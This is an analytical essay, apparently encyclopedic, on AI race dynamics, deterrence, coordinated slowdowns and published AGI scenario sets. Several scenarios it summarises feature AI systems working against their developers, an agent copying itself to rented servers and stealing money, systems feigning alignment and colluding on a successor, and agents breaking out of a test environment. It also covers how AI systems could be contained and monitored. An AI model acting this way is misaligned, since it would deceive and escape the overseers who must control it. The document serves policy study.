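# Scenarios for the Period Just Before AGI: Coordinated Plans, Stockpiles, Deterrence and Balance of Power Among AI Systems

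## The period before AGI and the outcomes under discussion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. AI researchers, strategists and governments have written a good deal about the last few years before AGI, including who builds it, how fast, under what agreement, and what rivals do when they believe they are falling behind. Companies and states may race openly, agree to slow down, pause development while chips accumulate, or deter each other by threatening sabotage. Several powerful AI systems might also hold one another in check.

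### The main terms

Sources set different thresholds for AGI. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) without prescribing a definition. Most contributors settled on a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. A system could reach the lower threshold well before the higher one, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may have different events in mind.

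Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The quickest route to it from AGI would be an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress that results when AI systems do AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems take over part of the engineering, and the better systems that result do the next round better still. The loop may involve software alone, or also better chips and more factories to make them. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes an economy. That seems right about the economy, but the objection is weaker against the software loop, which needs no new factory.

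Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, and the amount of calculation they supply. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare compute in the AI era to uranium in the nuclear era. They argue that once AI agents can do skilled work, a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, and one with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those deterrents, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give a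 state a strategic monopoly. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from any network.

### Why strategists treat these years as unstable

AI capability is much harder to measure than planes and missiles, which analysts can count. Rendall and colleagues consider the available tests imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a confrontation expecting to win. Hidden cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, since a state may not know that a rival has already broken into its systems.

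A small lead can also become a large one. As an illustration, suppose two laboratories work at the same pace, one six months ahead of the other, and each laboratory's pace doubles once its own AI systems are good enough to help with the research. In the six months before the follower reaches that point, the leader makes what used to be a year's progress. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled, and any further speed-up would widen it again. However, some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

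Fear of such a gap can do harm before one exists. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival may act before it loses the chance, and recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike do not remove this danger. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, so even a mistaken belief can start a war.

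Contributors to that collection disagree about the remedy. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long "pre-AGI zone" in which rivals are uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions. She concludes that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because rivals would reach shared expectations sooner. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security, which he sees companies doing already. The editors suggest that much depends on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. The events of autumn 2026 are directly relevant to that question.

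### How near systems stood in autumn 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, however, because a company can write much more code without building better models any faster. Anthropic also wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

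The pace of model improvement is a better measure, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. The company crosses the threshold when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI.

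That finding held for about three months. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, with other factors probably mattering more in late 2025.

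The estimate is not very firm. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Many of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real research. Employees who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive, but this figure came from interviews and informal polls. The gap between twelvefold and twofold probably exists because people overrate their tools and because faster coding does not shorten experiments that have to run on the same chips.

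Human researchers still directed the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replying to the assessment. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

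METR also revisited the August finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the figures in Anthropic's private version implied a factor of 1.97. The data are too noisy to distinguish that from 2. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

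On 10 November Anthropic dropped its position that AI-driven acceleration fell short of its threshold. In an amended share prospectus, it declared the threshold met, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the safety documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on a doubling that it expects as well as on one that it observes. This rule is reasonable because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so outsiders could not check its forecast.

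Part of the evidence came from three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included, but a foreign government without spies inside the company would have seen only the public ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This suggests that Kreps was right about how little rivals can see, but her remedy looks weaker because the race itself was a reason for secrecy. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each faster generation also leaves less time to establish that a model is safe before it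 helps to build the next.

### The outcomes

In an open race, companies and states develop AI as fast as money, chips and talent allow. Rendall and colleagues think this could end badly in three ways: a rival wins the race, the contest starts a war, or developers lose control of what they have built. A developer that dislikes the pace may still not slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026. In November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic released a new model and disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October prospectus as a statement that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and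 that it expects to lose to rivals unless its AI systems start improving themselves.

Under a coordinated plan, the parties racing to build AGI agree instead to slow down together, build it in a joint project or halt altogether. Each version needs verification, a way for the parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement, and each is vulnerable to a covert project, a hidden AI programme that breaks it. *AI 2040*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a fictional future history in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. The group wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

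Parties can build up stockpiles for as long as a pause in AI research lasts, unless the agreement prevents it. A stockpile is compute, or unpublished or unused methods, that a party holds ready but does not use for fast AI research. A party that breaks the agreement after such a build-up starts with far more chips than anyone had when the pause began, and may need much less time to reach superintelligence. One proposed safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, an agreed arrangement in which each side can disable or destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal.

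Rivals may also restrain each other without an agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, states don't attempt to gain AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The threat works only if rivals notice the attempt in time, and it is difficult to judge from outside how close a project is to AGI.

A balance of power among AI systems is a different sort of check because the systems restrain one another. A world is unipolar if one power or AI system dominates it, and multipolar if several have comparable strength. In a multipolar world, if one AI system tried to take control, others might be able to detect, expose or resist it. This depends on the systems opposing one another. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, may share a flaw or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with the people they work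 for.

These outcomes can combine, and AI 2040 combines most of them. The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* highlights a verified slowdown, many companies and countries near the frontier, and a regime in which no state can safely turn a large compute cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, readers looked for ways one outcome might turn into another. One noted that compute keeps growing in the story while the plan holds back progress in algorithms, so a cheap new method would have an unusually large effect. Another asked what would keep an agreement stable once both governments knew such a method and could run it in secret. A third thought the authors expected the treaty to fall apart eventually and the race to resume with all the chips added during the years of restraint.

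### Scenarios, recommendations and forecasts

A scenario is a step-by-step account of how events could unfold, and it is not a claim about their likelihood unless one is explicitly included. A recommendation is a proposal about what someone should do. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and is most useful with a probability, so that others can score it later.

A scenario can be a prediction or a recommendation. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, was their best guess at the future. The same group calls AI 2040 "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list, so the year in its title is not an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since changed his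 view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, which does not require him to change his view of whether they should.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, mixes different kinds of claim about MAIM, which can confuse readers. The abstract says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while the introduction calls it a form of deterrence that "could emerge". The executive summary calls it potentially stable and recommends measures to maintain it, including clearly communicated escalation ladders and data centres far from cities. A minister who reads the abstract may conclude that any state bidding for dominance today will meet sabotage, and may plan on that basis. If no government has settled who is making the threat, what act would trigger it and how anyone would detect that act in time, the minister is relying on a deterrent that does not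 yet exist.

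## Written scenarios and how they are made

Authors who write about the years before AGI mostly use one of two methods. Some write a single story in chronological order and ask at each point what would happen next, which makes them explain how each event leads to another. Others list the most important questions, combine the possible answers, and write up a few of the combinations. This method makes people think about futures they don't expect.

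### One story at a time

*AI 2027* is the best-known single story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on extrapolated trends, wargames, expert comments and experience of working at OpenAI. In these wargames, people play presidents, company heads and AI systems, and their moves can surprise the game's designers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time and, according to a set of study notes (Knowt's *AI 2027*), started again many times until the events fitted together. Making events fit gets harder the further ahead the story goes. In 2021, Kokotajlo tried to write a story alone that went all the way to AGI, but he admits in his announcement of *AI 2027* that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

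In the story, a leading American company hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems, until staff find signs that the best of them is working against the company. The company carries on in the Race ending and holds back in the Slowdown ending. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The authors would therefore like to avoid even the more hopeful ending.

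AI 2027 follows roughly the most likely timing for AGI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in its footnotes that the authors' median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027.

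AI 2040 uses the same technique to recommend a course of action. Four of its AI Futures Project authors also wrote AI 2027. The team spent most of its time for a year on the project. The AI Futures Project says it did this to work things out step by step and not "rely on high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

The story turns on the American presidential election of 2028. By then, according to the AI education company SmarterX, AI is the biggest topic of the campaign, data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and most white-collar professions involve managing AI agents. The candidates converge on five competing plans:

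- Plan D is a race to superintelligence under light rules.
- Plan C spends part of America's lead on safety, under strong regulation.
- Plan B does the same while a US-led coalition tries to hold back China's AI.
- Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed with China.
- Plan S shuts development down under a global moratorium.

Plans A and S need China's consent, while the value of Plans B and C depends on how long a lead the United States has. If it is six months ahead and wants to stay ahead, Plan C allows less than six months of safety work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough to ensure that very capable systems share human aims. Someone who agrees with him and thinks the lead is short has a good reason to reject Plan C. Plan B might lengthen the lead, but China would have strong reasons to resist it.

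### Combining the main uncertainties

The British government uses the other method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that officials built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five factors that seemed important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. Then they tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

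The 2026 edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and rewrites all the evidence. It adds a scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, so that departments can test policies against them. The office does not assess how likely each scenario is.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 factors and kept nine, choosing those that mattered to policy and did not simply follow from one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question:

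- Can AI agents do ordinary office tasks reliably?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align systems that people can no longer check?
- Is America's lead over China shorter than a year?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Has anyone published the weights of a very powerful model, meaning the numbers that make it up?
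- Have Washington and Beijing both launched large projects to win the race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed to a binding limit on AI development?

Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The staff looked at pairs and triplets of answers, discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented, and their comments changed at least one result. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but added a long standoff after the experts argued that states might be more careful.

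The filters used to choose scenarios deserve more attention than they usually get, because an outcome can be missing from a set for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. The Centre says it left out a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Since the selection reflects the Centre's priorities, readers cannot judge how likely open models are to lead to disaster by counting the scenarios in which they do.

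Another filter removed any scenario with an arms race but no automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority. This looks wrong. Research counts as automated only at a threefold speed-up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9. The filter would have removed a world at that level in which two governments were racing. Yet the Centre's own Arms Race story includes such a period, since secret state projects begin in 2026 and research speeds up dramatically only in late 2027. The filter uses yes-or-no answers without dates, which do not show that the race came first.

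The Centre also dropped decisive strategic advantage from its nine questions because it thought superintelligence would probably bring one. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike concern that inference, but no two futures in the set differ on whether superintelligence brings such an advantage.

The Centre also charts the largest training run in each story, with compute growing at first by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest story and 3.5 in the fastest. It took these rates partly from outside projections, including those behind AI 2027, and fitted them to the narratives. The charts therefore help readers compare the stories but are not independent evidence for any of them.

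### Five stories with two endings each

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) give the full results in *Advanced AI*. Each story splits near the end, and the cause of the split is often more informative than the endings.

In The Plateau, progress slows for lack of good data and investors lose interest. The leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. If the run disappoints, share prices collapse and cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. The outcome is worse if the run succeeds, because a rival soon publishes a comparable model, a research collective removes its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments.

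In Big AI, three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced systems by mid-2027. The endings depend on how the companies use that position. In one, AI agents do around 40% of cognitive work in the United States by 2029, and most of the gains go to people who own capital. In the other, the companies threaten to withdraw from the European Union unless it weakens a data protection law, and the EU agrees. The companies then make the same threat to American states that want to audit hiring software.

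Diplomacy begins with an accident in late 2027. A user presses FrontierAI's agent Nova to make quick profits, and Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. Governments hold a summit and fund safety research. A year later, a cautious company asks the United States and China to ban models above a certain capability, including those that developers keep for internal use. The two presidents ban only the public release of more capable models, which each side can verify. They don't restrict internal research because neither trusts the other to stop.

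The outcome of that bargain depends on a scientific discovery. In the ending Licensed Utopia, researchers learn in 2029 to detect whether a model is being deceptive. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that requires companies to get a licence, accept audits and on-site inspections, and pay a 25% tax. In Unstable Pause, the best models stop reasoning in readable language, and researchers understand them less and less. By 2031 the potential gains are large enough that the American president makes an exception and lets FrontierAI run research agents in classified data centres for a year. Beijing makes the same exception within days, and neither side has to cheat.

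In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments start directing frontier AI development. China steals American models in 2027. In February 2028 the United States knocks out much of the power supply to China's main AI project, but this delays the project by only a month. China retaliates, with little effect because American data centres have backup generators. China then proposes a pause, which the United States rejects because it cannot verify compliance. The ending depends on what China does next. If China invades Taiwan, automated command systems escalate within seconds and both sides bomb data centres. If it blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, the United States suspends some military AI programmes, and outside auditors move into data centres and chip plants. The EU gains influence as an enforcer and becomes a third bloc.

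In Take-off, AI systems do nearly all the research at the leading American and Chinese companies by the summer of 2028, and by 2030 the leaders of organisations mostly approve what the systems recommend. The story then has two alternative endings. In The Cognitive Revolution, the systems mostly serve human welfare. In Loss of Control, they have only pretended to serve it, and they bargain with one another to build a common successor. Nobody in the story could have told in 2030 which ending they were heading for, so the good ending is a matter of luck.

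### The British, MIRI and RAND sets

The five British scenarios describe the world in 2030 more than the path to it. The Government Office for Science groups them by how far AI capability has advanced. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, few organisations give AI much autonomy and little changes. In Open Frontier, freely available models come close to the best closed ones, many countries compete, and attackers gain more than defenders.

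If progress continues at its current rate, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone complies. In Transformation Economy, companies replace many workers and most of the profits leave Britain. In Take-Off, the fast case, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China race, and the systems conceal goals they picked up in training.

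*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios that differ in what governments do, and lists about 400 research questions related to them. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that now works mainly on policy and communication. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the US government races for unilateral control. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, which is similar to MAIM, countries progress slowly because rivals would interfere with faster progress.

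They ask what each scenario would need to work and whether it could last. They have seen no credible story in which Light-Touch is stable, since governments will want control once AI matters to armies and economies. Sabotage requires security that can stop terrorists but not rival states. Ending a halt safely might take decades of research, and they concede that a halt is not a complete strategy.

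Their ratings favour the halt, which they give a low risk of lost control, misuse and war, and a middling risk that the world gets stuck under a bad regime. They rate the National Project as high risk on everything except misuse. These ratings are the authors' own judgement and rest on the belief that losing control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks alignment is easier would rate the National Project as less risky and might prefer its central control to a halt that delays the benefits of AI.

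*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios that vary in how centralised AGI development is and whether the result is good or bad for the United States. RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) highlights three of them, titled Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle. Sorting scenarios by national advantage is useful to American planners but less helpful for judging an agreement, which has to leave both sides better off to last.

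### Which outcomes recur

| Set | Scenario | Who leads | Who agrees | What restrains a cheat | Ending or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Race; Slowdown | One American company, with China behind | Rival AI systems strike a bargain | Only that bargain | Extinction, or power in very few hands |
| AI Futures Project | Plan D | American companies | No one | No deal to break | Superintelligence as soon as possible |
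| | Plans B and C | The United States | The US and allies (B); no one abroad (C) | No deal with China to break | Superintelligence after some delay for safety |
| | Plan A | Many companies in several countries | The US and China, then others | Verification, and the threat to destroy newer compute | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| | Plan S | No one | All major powers | A global moratorium | Development stops |
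| Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt | No one, once the halt begins | Most of the world | Monitoring of chips, and enforcement | Careful development, perhaps decades later |
| | US National Project | One American project | No one | No deal to break | American control, if all goes well |
| | Light-Touch | Several companies | No one | No deal to break | Unstable; gives way to another scenario |
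| | Threat of Sabotage | Several states, all slowed | No one needs to | Sabotage | Uncertain; at best an agreement |
| Özcan and colleagues | The Plateau | Many developers | Several governments, on open models, in one ending | Harmonised national laws | Useful, modest AI, or a hacking epidemic |
| | Big AI | Three American companies | The companies, against regulators | No deal to break | Dependence on a few firms |
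| | Diplomacy | American companies, then China's | The US and China, later dozens of states | Inspections in one ending, little in the other | Licensed growth, or a renewed race |
| | Arms Race | Two state projects | No one, or both under nuclear threat | Auditors and fear of war | War, or three blocs |
| | Take-off | One American and one Chinese company | No one | No deal to break | AI runs the world, kindly or not |
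| Government Office for Science | All five | From a US lead to many countries | Allies, in Augmented Growth | Standards that are hard to check | From modest change to AI that resists control |

A US–China race appears in every set of scenarios in the table and often ends in war or loss of control. Agreements are also common, but the scenarios differ on how much a treaty can cover. In Diplomacy, negotiators restrict only what they can see. Plan A also restricts research, and the MIRI scenario goes as far as a halt.

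Only the scenarios made by combining uncertainties include a slowdown in the technology. The British and Brussels groups made capability one of their questions, so they had to write a future in which it disappoints. The AI Futures Project and MIRI expect superintelligence within years, so they had no reason to include a plateau in their stories. Özcan and colleagues offer five futures without saying how likely each is. In one of them, The Plateau, a shortage of investment holds back larger models by late 2026. Investment has so far grown instead, with vast spending commitments from Anthropic in the same period, but covering the possibility of a plateau is still a real advantage of combining uncertainties.

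Some outcomes appear only once. Only Barnett and Scher depict sabotage as a stable long-term arrangement; in Arms Race the same kind of attack delays a rival by a month and helps bring on a crisis. Plan A is the only scenario in which governments arrange to destroy the chips built since the deal. The EU becomes a great power in AI enforcement only in the Brussels set, and the British set describes profits flowing out of Britain. Authors seem to think most about the dangers and opportunities closest to home.

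Recurrence is also weaker evidence than it looks because the groups consult and borrow from one another, so their agreement should count for much less than independent discoveries would. The Centre for Future Generations lists among those it consulted Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Jeff Alstott of RAND, and three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which has its own set of scenarios, *AI National Security Scenarios*, with findings it describes as preliminary. Barnett and Scher took their sabotage scenario largely from Hendrycks and colleagues, and their National Project from stories by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei.

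### What the detail is worth

Errors are easier to see in a detailed scenario than in a vague call for "international cooperation". For example, a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that nobody in AI 2040 considers nationalising the AI companies. He argued that governments have legal powers and precedents for it, and that in an election about unpopular companies, the candidate with the simplest remedy may win. This is a serious gap because Plan A relies on many private developers staying in business under their own governments' rules.

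Numbers help in the same way. Commenters also pointed out a footnote in which world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, which is absurd. The authors probably meant growth of 200 times. That is between seven and eight doublings in ten years, which fits the scenario's limit of one doubling a year, as reported by 80,000 Hours.

But every added detail also makes the whole story less likely. For example, a plan might need five things to happen in order: the two governments negotiate, they sign, the inspections work, no covert project gets ahead, and researchers solve alignment in the time gained. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has only about a 33% chance. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, and it is easy to miss because a more detailed story feels more believable.

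Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a US National Project, including keeping the lead, avoiding war and preventing a power grab. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be 21%. An opponent could run the same calculation on Barnett and Scher's own proposal, which needs broad agreement, working controls and then perhaps decades of restraint. Comparing the two plans this way requires doing the calculation for both.

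The calculation also needs two corrections. First, the ending may be more likely than the plot, because other events could also lead to it. For instance, governments in the example might slow down without a treaty, each for its own reasons. Second, a plan can have backups. If inspections have an independent backup that also works 80% of the time, that step fails only 4% of the time, and the plan's chance of success rises from 33% to 39%. It is therefore useful to identify which steps in a scenario have no substitute. In Plan A, verification may be one of them.

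Another way to avoid a long chain of steps is to assume the first few. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets aside whether or when AGI will emerge and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. This makes the argument stronger, but it leaves out the period when governments still have time to choose.

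### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours his own assessment of AI 2027 in July 2026. The scenario's most disputed prediction concerned METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI system can complete by itself. The time horizon had been growing exponentially, with a steady doubling time, and AI 2027 predicted that growth would become superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. Kokotajlo thinks this is happening, but accepts that it is hard to tell because METR's tasks are now too easy for the best systems. Alexander, a co-author, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the scenario had correctly predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

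Kokotajlo and Lifland credit the 2021 scenario with anticipating chatbots, step-by-step reasoning by models, export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. These were impressive predictions to make in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But they are assessing their own work, and the scenario's accuracy can't be judged without also counting the predictions it got wrong.

The successes so far also come from the easier part of the story, extrapolating a trend in coding ability for a year or two. Predicting what a president will do, or what goals a superhuman system will have, takes a different skill, and both endings of AI 2027 depend on such predictions. The endings may also never get a clean test, because the scenario could change what people do. Vice President Vance has read it, according to 80,000 Hours, and if it persuades enough people like him to change course, its forecast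 will be wrong because they heeded the warning.

One scenario's link between an AI accident and a political response can already be compared with events. Özcan and colleagues placed Nova's escape in late 2027 and had governments at an emergency summit within months. In July 2026, more than a year before the date in the story, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The summit in the story depends on leaders treating such an accident as a reason to slow down, but they may instead conclude that they cannot risk slowing down while their rivals build similar systems.

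## Coordinated plans: a verified slowdown, a joint project or a halt

Governments that fear falling behind might still slow down if they could check that their rivals were doing the same. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in AI 2040, depends on such checks. A second design puts all the leading AI work into a single project, and a third, a draft treaty from MIRI, postpones superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

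### Plan A in order

The deal begins in 2029. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are, how many they have and how many more they are producing, and let each other inspect the sites. Alexander, who also wrote parts of AI 2040, explains on Astral Codex Ten how the two governments would gain control of the chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all within reach of one government or the other. The governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they comply. Investigators trace older chips through sales records. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit.

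Training stops for about six months while engineers set up the monitoring equipment. Data centres may still run existing models for customers (inference), but they may not change those models or train new ones.

When training resumes, it takes place in separate data centres, and companies publish logs of what they do there, including their designs and training methods. They keep the weights secret so that terrorists cannot strip out the safeguards, and they keep customers' conversations private. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable a new model may be, and both raise it at the same rate.

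In the mid-2030s they stop raising it. By then AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession, a level it would have reached in 2030 without the deal. Companies can still run more copies of these systems, so the economy keeps growing very fast. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even this "slowdown" would be bewildering to live through. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a dividend from the state.

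Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, with vast numbers of expert-level AI systems doing most of the labour. Nobody has to trust these systems at first, because they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AI systems from other companies monitor them. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion and superintelligence follow. Alexander admits that the ending is quick for the sake of the story, and would wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advised it.

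Waiting before that handover is riskier because the deal may not last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or degrading significantly within ten years. Plan A allows the second pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but that permission is of little use if the agreement has failed.

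### The four principles

Kokotajlo lists four principles, roughly in order of importance:

- Buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions.
- Make research on frontier AI public.
- Spread AI widely among companies and countries.
- Keep progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses the parties destroy the chips added since it began.

The extra time from a slowdown is only useful if researchers can do something with it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the example of a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers would have spent those years studying systems that nobody uses now. The piece therefore argues for letting AI become more capable during the slowdown, since more capable systems can help with safety research and are more like the systems that people will eventually need to control.

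A slowdown also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Many current models reason in ordinary language, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned in numbers no person could read might do the same work with fewer chips, and in a race a developer would be tempted to switch. Under a deal, all the developers can agree to keep their models reasoning in ordinary language and to use more chips.

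The author estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50% under a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, good management improves the odds more than the slowdown itself does, and the plan needs governments to make fine technical judgements for a decade.

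The plan calls for more developers near the frontier, even though any of them could make a dangerous mistake, because it treats monopoly as the greater danger. Kokotajlo fears that a company with by far the best AI could train it to sway elections without anyone noticing, and that whoever controlled superintelligence could eventually command armies of robots. If several companies in several countries offer similar systems, and everyone can see how each company trained its system, customers can leave a company whose AI serves a hidden agenda.

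The first two principles bring this about. Without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead does not grow, and published research lets any company with enough money for chips catch up.

A company gains little from published research, because its competitors can copy it at once. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes this as a benefit where it slows progress in capability, but publication also removes the reward for safety research. Governments would have to replace that reward with large subsidies, or perhaps with temporary patents. Companies would also lose valuable trade secrets and would probably fight the plan.

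Even some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough. He replied that monthly audits would leave a company free to do what it liked between visits. Auditors might also not recognise dangerous work that a company had presented as alignment research, whereas rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise and the motive to expose it.

### What inspectors would check

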